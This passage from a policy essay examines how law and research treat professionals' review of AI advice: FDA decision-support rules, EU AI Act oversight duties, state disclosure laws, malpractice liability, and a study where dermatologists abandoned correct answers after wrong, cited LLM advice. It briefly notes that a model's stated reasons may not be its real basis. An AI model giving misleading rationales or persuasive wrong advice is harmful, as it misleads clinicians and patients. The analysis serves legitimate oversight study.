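American law defines medical devices broadly enough to include software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, narrows this definition by excluding some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a health lawyer, told Payne that Congress saw no need to regulate such software because physicians still made the decisions, and state boards regulate physicians. The boards therefore hold doctors responsible for reviewing the software's output, and the FDA does not regulate software that lets them do so.

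Software must meet four criteria to qualify. The FDA explains how it interprets them in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

Software fails Criterion 1 if it acquires, processes or analyses a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from equipment that takes repeated measurements. Software can use one blood-glucose result from a laboratory and still meet the criterion, but software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor remains a device because those readings form a pattern.

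Under Criterion 2, the software must display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, such as symptoms and test results, or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines and published studies.

Under Criterion 3, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. The FDA takes this to cover software that informs a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. Software that lists treatment options can meet the criterion, even if it ranks them. Software does not meet it if it gives a specific treatment directive or makes recommendations to patients or their carers.

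Criterion 4 requires the software to be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient. The FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs as input, and how to obtain it;
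- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
- the facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including any that are missing.

The FDA gives automation bias as one reason for this criterion. It says the bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because the software did not prompt them, and that the bias increases when they have to act urgently.

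### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 without first seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review. It issued a minor correction on 29 January. The most important change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. Such software still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

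The FDA also moved its objection to urgent uses from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things New FDA Updates Flip Expectations for the Med Tech Industry* describes the new guidance as loosening positions the agency had defended only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental move towards deregulation. Covington is right about urgent uses, since software that warns of sepsis or a stroke is still a device. The new reasoning is also better, because an alarm may leave the decision entirely to the doctor and still allow no time to examine the evidence for it.

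### The same list, inside and outside the exemption

Suppose the clinic buys software that reads the dizzy patient's message, his medication list and the blood-pressure readings from his last few visits. It shows the clinician a ranked list of three options: ask about fluid loss and order a blood test, lower the dose, or continue the tablet and advise him to stand up slowly. It also links to the relevant guideline and the drug's label, shows the passages that apply to him, and displays a warning that the chart contains nothing about vomiting or fluid intake. The developer has described how it built and tested the product, and the clinician has time to read all this.

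That version probably falls within the exemption. It resembles one of the FDA's examples, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient's type of cancer. The program supplies the full reports of the studies it relies on, explains how it selected them and identifies the ones that best match the patient.

Suppose the developer removes the links and the note to make the screen less cluttered. The three options remain, word for word, but the software is now a device because the clinician can no longer see what supports them. The FDA gives a similar example of a program that ranks depression treatments. The program lists the facts it took from the chart, and the decision is not urgent. The program still fails Criterion 4 because it neither provides the full studies nor shows which of them involved similar patients.

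Other changes would have the same effect even if the links and the note stayed.

| Change to the product | Criterion it fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It sends the list directly to the patient | 3 | The patient is not a health care professional |
| It analyses readings from a monitor he wears all day | 1 | Repeated measurements form a pattern |
| Its purpose is to decide whether he needs emergency care tonight | 4 | The clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis |
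| It gives one instruction, to keep taking the tablet | 3 | This is a specific treatment directive |

The clinic's original draft reply contained such an instruction. The new policy on single recommendations would not clearly protect it, because pausing the tablet was also a reasonable option for a patient who had been vomiting. The vomiting was not in the chart, so the software could not have taken it into account. A developer might respond that its product drafts correspondence and makes no recommendations, and the guidance does not settle whether that is correct.

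### Can a model show the basis for its advice?

A language model will readily generate reasons for its ranking and cite a guideline. Whether this satisfies Criterion 4 depends on whether the "basis" of a recommendation means the medical evidence for it or the process by which the model produced it.

Clinicians can check the evidence as a lawyer checks a cited case, by opening the guideline, confirming that it exists and comparing it with the patient's circumstances. They can learn much less about how the model produced its ranking, because its stated reasons may be medically sound but not the actual basis for the ranking.

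One of the FDA's examples shows how much information clinicians need to check a program's recommendations. The program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and explained its purpose and intended users, who have time to consider its suggestions. It still doesn't meet the FDA's standard, because clinicians cannot tell which details it took from the patient's record, whether the developer tested it on data independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

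A general-purpose chatbot would struggle to meet that standard. Its users can type anything, so the developer cannot list the required inputs in advance. Its training text is too large and varied for a doctor to judge whether it represents the clinic's patients. A narrower product could do much better if it retrieved passages from a fixed set of guidelines, displayed them next to the matching chart entries and flagged what was missing, and if its developer published results on similar patients. The guidance names "AI/ML techniques" among the acceptable methods and allows developers to satisfy the criterion in other ways, so it does not rule out language models. Real citations that the clinician can open may therefore meet a large part of the criterion, but fluent reasons alone should not. The clinician still could not tell from those citations whether the model had left out another guideline.

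Criterion 4 concerns whether the developer intends the software to let clinicians review the basis for its suggestions, but it does not require any clinician to do so, and better citations would not fix this. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis, but a product could pass such a test and then go to a clinic where doctors approve its suggestions unread. Neither the agency nor the doctor would then have checked anything, although the law excused the agency on the assumption that the doctor would check.

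### The 2026 consultation on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA opened a consultation with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to act on the paper's ideas.

The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. It treats independence as a continuum, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting itself. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should".

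Conversation makes classification harder, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A chatbot might first tell the dizzy patient that many people feel light-headed on a new tablet and, several messages later, tell him to keep taking his tablet. The FDA also asks whether software poses more risk in the hands of patients, who may be less able to judge its reliability, and raises a similar question about general practitioners who use a tool in a specialist's field. Both questions concern whether the reviewer knows enough to review the output, which Criterion 4 largely assumes of a licensed user who has the relevant information.

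Generative AI is also difficult to test. The FDA usually expects developers to test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, but for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large", according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency is therefore considering an assessment modelled partly on how hospitals and licensing bodies evaluate clinicians. Developers would first test the software's knowledge, analysis, safety and communication, then confirm the results in a more realistic setting, such as by running it alongside normal care without letting it affect any patient.

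The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which might include clinicians reviewing samples of its output. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency has not decided how to divide that monitoring among manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians. The division matters because the underlying model's developer may update it after a clinic has bought the product, and individual doctors would struggle to notice.

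Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies a large gap in the FDA's paper, which does not say which generative AI functions are devices. The clinic therefore could not use the FDA's paper to determine whether its reply-drafting tool is a device. Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away.

The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups want it to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two scales but wants the FDA to keep software that is not legally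 a device out of the framework (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

The providers' argument is strong for the product as a whole. A developer can run a model on thousands of cases and measure how often it gives dangerous advice, while a clinician sees only a few of its answers and may never learn which were wrong. The argument is weaker for individual answers, because the developer cannot ask the dizzy patient about vomiting. The Chamber's request would leave the exempt products, whose main safeguard is the clinician's review, outside any new system of testing and monitoring.

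### What Europe requires of the reviewer's employer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system's performance, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep the system's logs. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case, but a hospital that allowed its doctors ten seconds per patient would find it hard to show that they could interpret the output correctly.

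These articles come closer than the American rules to addressing Cohen's criticism, because they give duties to the developer and the hospital as well. American device law exempts some software on the assumption that a clinician can review its output. EU device rules often require an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, even though a doctor makes the final decision. Software that needs such an assessment is generally high-risk under the AI Act.

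The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Until the duties apply, hospitals can use the two articles as a guide to good practice, but patients cannot rely on them.

Lawyers get much less attention. Annex III covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, and it extends to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It does not cover a law firm that uses the same model to advise a client. If the tenant's dispute reached court, Article 14 would eventually apply to a research system built for the judge, but not to the one that drafted her lawyer's memo. The list is meant to address the power of courts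 over the people before them, and it does not protect a client who never reaches court because she received bad advice.

### Review in California and Texas

Some American states restrict particular uses of AI, such as therapy, but California and Texas have more general rules about clinician review. Review has opposite effects in the two states on what the patient learns.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. It does not cover messages about appointments or bills. Each message must carry a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. These requirements do not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read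 and reviewed" the message.

The clinic can therefore either send the dizzy patient the model's reply unread, with a disclaimer, or have a clinician read it and send it without one. The disclaimer warns the patient that no professional has read the advice, and the waiver gives the clinic a reason to have someone read it. But the law does not define an adequate review. The clinic can omit the disclaimer whether a nurse skims the draft or telephones the patient before approving it, and the patient cannot tell which happened.

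Texas's SB 1188, whose AI provisions took effect in September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's medical record, provided they act within the scope of their licence. They must follow the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records when reviewing all records created with AI. They must also tell patients that they use AI for this purpose, even if they have reviewed the results carefully.

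The Texas rule is better for a patient who wants to know how a clinician reached a decision, and it names a standard a board can use to judge the review. But a standard for records mainly concerns whether the record is accurate and complete. If nobody asks the dizzy patient about vomiting, an AI-written note can accurately record everything he and the clinic said, and a clinician who compares the note with the exchange will find nothing to correct.

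## Who pays when the advice causes harm?

A medical board can discipline a careless doctor, and a judge can fine a lawyer for citing an invented case, but neither penalty compensates the patient or the client. To get compensation, they usually have to bring a claim for negligence, which lawyers call malpractice when the defendant is a professional. They can also bring a claim against the hospital, the law firm or the developer, over which licensing bodies have little power.

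### What the patient or client must prove

A negligence claim has four elements: a duty of care owed to the claimant, a breach of that duty by falling below the standard of care, causation, and damage that the law compensates. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same framework in the United States and Germany, where the patient generally has to prove the case.

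Suppose the clinician sends the dizzy patient the model's draft without reading it. The patient keeps taking the blood-pressure tablet while dehydrated and suffers kidney damage. Duty is easy to show because he is the clinic's patient, even though software wrote the reply. Breach depends on what a reasonable clinician would have done with his message, and medical experts would testify about whether she should have asked about vomiting. To prove causation, he must show that asking would probably have prevented the injury. If his kidneys had already failed before he wrote to the clinic, even a reckless reply caused him no loss. If he recovered within a day, the harm is too small to justify a lawsuit.

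The model's output is mostly relevant to whether the clinician breached her duty of care. It is one of the circumstances in which she acted, and either side can use it. The clinician might argue that a well-tested tool supported her decision, while the claimant might point to an on-screen warning that she ignored.

A client who sues a lawyer must prove the same four elements, but causation is often harder to prove. Suppose the notice the tenant received was valid, but the lawyer repeated the memo's mistake and told her she could stay. The landlord takes her to court and wins. The lawyer should have checked the memo, but correct advice would not have saved her home. Her losses from the bad advice are the landlord's legal costs, the eviction judgment on her record, and the time and moving money she might have negotiated.

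Suppose the notice was defective and the lawyer told her to leave. To recover for the loss of her home, she must show that she would have won if she had contested the notice. American lawyers call this the "case within a case". English courts can instead award part of a lost claim's value, in proportion to its chance of success. But in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient in this way for a reduced chance of a cure.

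A lawyer can be fined for an invented citation even if the client has no claim against the lawyer. If real decisions support the same conclusion, the client may have lost nothing.

### Eight outcomes for one patient

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out when a doctor who used AI would be liable. Their example is a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely uses an AI tool to help set the dose of a chemotherapy drug. They vary whether the tool recommends the standard dose or an unusual one, whether its advice is right for her, and whether the doctor follows it.

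| Dose the tool recommends | Advice | Doctor's response | Result for the patient | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Right | Follows | Good | No |
| Standard | Right | Rejects | Harm | Yes |
| Standard | Wrong | Follows | Harm | No |
| Standard | Wrong | Rejects | Good | No |
| Unusual | Right | Follows | Good | No |
| Unusual | Right | Rejects | Harm | No |
| Unusual | Wrong | Follows | Harm | Yes |
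| Unusual | Wrong | Rejects | Good | No |

The patient is harmed in four of the eight cases. The doctor is liable in two of those four, and in both the doctor departed from standard care. A doctor who gives the standard dose is not liable, even when the tool correctly recommended a different dose and the patient is harmed by not receiving it.

A doctor who mainly wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore give the standard dose every time and use the tool only to confirm it. The professors thought this wasteful. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes their warning that doctors may reject a better recommendation, "in some cases to patients' detriment". The waste grows as models improve, because a model can improve on standard practice only by departing from it.

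The professors also expected the standard of care to shift, which could happen in two ways. First, medical custom could change. Courts have traditionally measured doctors against what other doctors customarily do, and AI is now present in most American practices, so a court may soon regard consulting it as ordinary for some tasks. That would not make following its answer customary. Second, the legal test itself is changing. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) that some jurisdictions have moved from custom to the "reasonable physician" test. Under that test, a jury could find the standard dose unreasonable if a tool with a strong record had warned against it.

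Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that legal responsibility should depend on the institution's validation of a tool and on the tool's explainability, because overall gains can mask systematic harm to minority groups. The point about overall gains is sound, since a court has to judge the care of one patient. Explainability is a less dependable safeguard with language models, because the reasons they give for an answer may not be the real ones. A court would learn more from evidence that the tool works on similar patients.

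The professors' analysis still fits a doctor considering an unusual recommendation from a tool that nobody has tested on similar patients, but it fits much less well when a validated tool flags a danger and the doctor does nothing.

### What jurors make of it

They also assume that jurors will apply the law as written. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but both sides bargain with a jury's likely verdict in mind.

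In March 2020 Tobia and colleagues tested the chemotherapy case on a representative sample of American adults. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the tool recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The main analysis covered 1,356 people and excluded those who failed comprehension checks.

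Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable decision.

| Tool's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
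|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In both 2020 and 2023, the American participants gave a lower rating to a doctor who rejected the tool's advice to use an unusual dose than to one who accepted its advice to use the standard dose. Both doctors gave the patient 900 mg, so the ratings depended on more than whether the care was standard. In 2020 the participants even preferred a doctor who gave the unusual dose on the tool's advice to one who gave the standard dose against it. In 2023 that preference was too small to distinguish from chance. All four groups gave their lowest average rating to the doctor who rejected a standard recommendation.

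Both research teams conclude that people give weight to whether the care was standard and whether the doctor agreed with the tool. The German doctors seemed to give agreement more weight than the lay participants did. The fear that malpractice law forces doctors to ignore AI therefore looks exaggerated. But the effects are modest. Among Americans, the gap between the best and worst ratings shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 in three years, and only one average in the table falls below the midpoint of 4. Unlike these participants, real jurors would also hear opposing experts argue about the tool.

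*When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) describes a more recent experiment by Michael Bruno and colleagues, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding on a brain scan that an AI system had correctly flagged. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the alert, nearly 75% of participants found a breach of the duty of care. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and again after the alert, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times.

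The extra reading didn't help the patient, but participants probably took it as a sign of diligence. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says radiologists already face pressure not to disagree with these systems.

Lawsuits add to the pressure on doctors to follow a tool's advice, because juries hear about only some of the disagreements between doctors and tools. A doctor who correctly overrules a tool prevents an injury, so nobody sues. The disagreements that reach a jury are those in which the doctor was wrong, and the tool's correct answer is in evidence.

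### What the developer's contract does

A patient can also try to sue the company that made the tool. The Alabama Supreme Court considered such a claim in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a wrongful-death case about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026), the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

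A contract between a developer and a clinic can't normally take away the rights of a patient who never signed it, but it can be evidence of what each party agreed to do. If the contract calls the software an "assistive tool" and leaves medical decisions to doctors, the developer can argue that it never took responsibility for the patient's care. That wording can save the developer a great deal of money. A company whose chatbot advises the public directly can't argue that a doctor was responsible for the decisions.

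*Sampson* is one state's decision about one product, and other states' courts need not follow it. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American judges increasingly hold AI companies responsible for the systems they build and put into use, and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible". He may be right about the general direction of the law, but a developer with a carefully written licence will still cite *Sampson*.

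Developers' standard terms also make the user responsible. *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (Silvertooth, 2026) gives typical wording, including "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions." Silvertooth, a psychiatrist who served on expert panels for the Texas Medical Board, recalls that nobody there ever asked about a product's terms of service. She advises doctors to treat each disclaimer as an instruction, so that "Output may contain errors" means the doctor has to find them. She complains that a doctor who merely signs finished work receives "a reviewer's liability without the conditions a real reviewer would have".

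Other clauses determine how the two businesses split the cost. A limitation of liability caps what the developer owes its customer. An indemnity is one party's promise to reimburse the other for certain claims. Suppose the clinic pays $30,000 a year for its reply-drafting tool, the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, and the dizzy patient settles with the clinic for $600,000. The clinic could recover at most $30,000 from the developer, even if the tool was the main cause of the harm. If the clinic had also agreed to indemnify the developer and the patient sued both, the clinic might have to pay the developer's share too. Such terms can shift liability long before a case reaches court (Medical Economics, 2025).

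Contracts can move the risk from the developer to the lawyer or doctor, who can seldom pass it on to the people they advise. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not limit future malpractice liability to a client unless another lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission, and many other courts take a similar view.

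Even without a protective licence, suing a developer is difficult. In comments reported by Medical Brief, Cohen says patients may be unable to get information about how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the bad outcome. However, Berz writes that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information within its control, which would give some help to a patient whose clinic or developer had deleted the exchange.

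The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from September 2025, would go further by letting people sue AI developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. The law firm Baker Donelson contrasts the bill with the Trump America AI Act, a March 2026 discussion draft that would also give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Under that draft, a hospital that substantially modified a system could be liable as a developer. If the hospital and the original developer had both contributed to the harm, the patient could collect the full amount from either. A hospital that adapts a general model to its own records would therefore take on more risk than one that buys a finished product.

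### Does the blame fall on the person with least control?

Crootof and colleagues borrowed the term "moral crumple zone" from the anthropologist M.C. Elish. One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. Elish argues that blaming the pilots diverted attention from the system's design, which gave them little practice flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

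A professional is in a crumple zone only if they had little control over the error and blaming them shields someone who had more. By that test, most of the lawyers punished for invented citations were not in one, because they could have checked the citations in minutes. Bruno's fictional radiologist was not in one either, since the scan was on the screen and the AI's warning was correct.

*Sampson* is harder to classify. The developer was protected, but whether the doctors had real control depends on what they could have learned from the patient's history and their own examination.

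Bettelheim describes the American Medical Association's concern that a system might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the doctor might be unable to verify those inputs. Legal and medical experts also worry that systems that sort patients by urgency might misjudge a case without the attending doctor's knowledge, leaving the doctor unable to review the decision.

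Nurses can be in a similar position. Michelle Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, describes a hospital tool that scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it estimates the risk of sepsis at 25% or more. A patient at 24% triggers no alert, and if the hospital has also dropped the screening that nurses used to do at the start of each shift, the nurse might have no prompt to look more closely. The nurse can still observe the patient, but someone else chose the threshold and changed the routine.

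The clinician with the dizzy patient falls somewhere in between. She had some control, because she could have caught the error by asking one question. But if the clinic gave her thirty seconds for each message, it had more control than she did.

In principle, a professional is not negligent for missing something that no reasonable colleague could have caught, so a doctor who had no control over the error should win the case. But if the licence also protects the developer from liability, the injured patient may receive nothing. Elish's idea draws attention to the unfairly blamed professional, but in these cases the patient often bears the loss.

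The crumple zone is a better description of who takes the blame than of who pays the damages. When a professional loses a case, someone else usually pays. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and malpractice insurers cover most of the rest. The blame falls more on the professional, who also bears the strain of the lawsuit. American insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to a national data bank, which hospitals check when they hire. A brief in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised in Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, warned of a "no-win" position in which doctors must rely on opaque tools and remain fully accountable for the outcome.

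### The case for a shield, and against it

The AMA has argued since at least its 2023 principles that the law should limit doctors' liability for using AI, saying that concern about liability makes them hesitate to adopt it. In October 2026 it published a fuller framework. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the framework assigns distinct responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to act as the safeguard between a tool and the patient when they cannot control how others built or installed the tool. It also objects to the indemnity clauses in developers' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

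In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Manufacturers and vendors would be responsible, and the doctor would not face a malpractice claim. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required doctors to use a particular product. The AMA also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Without that insurance, a patient who won a judgment against a small company with no money would collect little.

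Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, arguing that a "black box" makes flaws hard to find. A hospital could hold this position without accepting any limit on doctors' liability. It would also still have its own duties, which Medical Economics says include validating tools, training staff and auditing use. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

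The main objection to shielding doctors from liability is that they would have less reason to check a model's drafts. If the dizzy patient could sue only the developer, the clinician who sent the draft without reading it would have one less reason to read the next one.

It is uncertain how much checking would be lost, since insurance already pays most damages and a licensing board could still discipline a careless doctor. The threat of a lawsuit may encourage doctors to look independently, because Bruno's participants were more lenient toward a radiologist who had done so. But it may also encourage them to agree with the tool, which the chemotherapy experiments suggest can reduce their legal risk.

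A more basic objection to a shield is that careful doctors already have a defence. If a doctor reviewed the recommendation as a reasonable doctor would, she was not negligent. A shield would therefore change the result mainly for careless doctors and for careful ones whom a jury would misjudge. It might also spare careful doctors from having to defend themselves, a real benefit but smaller than the AMA's argument implies.

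Much would depend on what "as intended" means. Developers usually intend doctors to review the output, so a doctor who approved it unread might not qualify for the shield. That would preserve doctors' incentive to check. But developers write the instructions, and could demand so much verification that hardly any busy doctor would qualify.

The AMA's proposal is most convincing for tools that doctors must use. A hospital that imposes a tool chooses the product, the training and the time for review, so it should pay for errors that those choices made likely. The doctor should remain liable for errors that she had the time and information to catch.

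### What insurers ask and exclude

Lawyers and doctors usually rely on professional liability insurance to pay these claims. Some insurers now ask law firms whether they use generative AI, whether they have a written policy and who verifies the output. Medical insurers have also started asking about AI, usually about which tools a practice uses, how it tested them and how doctors record their decisions.

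An insurer may be able to cancel a policy or refuse a claim if the customer gave a materially false answer on the application. A firm that tells its insurer it checks every citation therefore needs to do so. If it cites a written checking procedure that nobody follows, it could end up worse off than if it had admitted that its checking was patchy.

Insurers first excluded AI outright in other kinds of business insurance. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a very broad AI exclusion for several products, including errors-and-omissions cover, which protects many businesses that provide professional services. Verisk, which supplies standard wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. General liability policies mainly cover accidents such as a fall in the waiting room, so those exclusions do not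 by themselves remove malpractice cover, but malpractice insurers could adapt the wording.

Malpractice insurance is usually written on a "claims-made" basis, which means that the policy in force when the client or patient makes a claim is the one that covers it. A firm that accepted an AI exclusion at its next renewal could therefore lose cover even for a letter it sent the year before.

Solicitors in England and Wales must carry insurance that meets minimum terms set by their regulator. Insurers may exclude only the matters on a fixed list, so they cannot simply add AI to the exclusions. Most American states do not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, and a client who wins a claim against an uninsured lawyer can recover only what the lawyer is able to pay.

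Ordinary policies have gaps as well. They commonly exclude fines and court sanctions, so the lawyers fined for invented citations may have had to pay the money themselves. They also cover only "professional services", a phrase insurers wrote with human professionals in mind. If the AI assistant on a law firm's website told the tenant that she could stay, the insurer might argue that the policy didn't cover the advice because no lawyer had given it.

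## Do professionals notice when the model is wrong?

Courts, licensing boards and insurers assume that a professional who reads a model's draft has a good chance of finding its mistakes. Researchers can test this by showing professionals wrong advice and counting how many accept it. In several such tests, doctors missed a large share of the errors, but researchers have done very few with lawyers.

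### Two reliance rates

A doctor who copies every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will score 90% and catch none of its errors, so accuracy alone doesn't measure how well someone reviews. To tell reviewing from copying, a researcher has to record the doctor's own answer before showing the model's, and then look at the cases where only one of the two was right.

Those cases yield two rates. The first is the share of wrong initial answers that the doctor corrects after correct advice. The second is the share of correct initial answers that the doctor keeps after wrong advice. A doctor who relied on the model appropriately would score close to 100% on both. A doctor who always copied the model would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse.

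*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice made by CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it cited, and could then change their answer. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can install on its own computers. The study invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

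The physicians made 736 decisions. The published counts give the second and third rows of this table, and the other two follow by subtraction.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the physicians corrected 110 answers and spoiled only 23. The first reliance rate was 110 out of 171, or 64.3%. The second was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. So when a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave way about one time in three. (The other six spoiled answers came when CORA agreed with the physician, and may have been slips.)

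The overall gain depended on CORA being right more often than the physicians. When they disagreed and one was right, CORA was right 171 times and the physician 48 times. If those numbers had been reversed, physicians correcting and spoiling answers at the same two rates would have corrected about 31 and spoiled about 61. An average improvement is therefore weak evidence that the physicians were reviewing CORA's answers well.

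Still, these physicians did not defer blindly. Chanda and colleagues point out that blind deference would have pushed the second rate towards zero, but it was far above zero.

### What happens when they check the sources

Rules for both professions call for checking a model's sources, and the physicians in this experiment had to do so. Before deciding whether to change an answer, they rated each cited passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's choice, with the relevant sentences highlighted for them.

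| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answer corrected after right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Right first answer kept after wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When none of the passages seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians nearly always held their ground. When one did, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 cases out of 23. (That this 23 matches the total of spoiled answers is a coincidence.)

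The physicians misjudged what the passages proved. They had already read the passages, so telling them to read the sources would not have helped. A passage can cover the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to settle the question. The clinician with the dizzy patient could open the drug's label, confirm that dizziness is common in the first weeks, and feel that she had checked the draft. The label would be genuine and the quotation accurate, but neither would establish whether a man who has been vomiting for two days should keep taking the tablet.

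Telling reviewers to check the sources is therefore not enough. They also have to ask whether a source establishes the claim for this particular person, and what facts would make it irrelevant. A missing citation can mislead them too. When the physicians saw no support for CORA's answer, they rejected correct advice in 33 of 50 cases.

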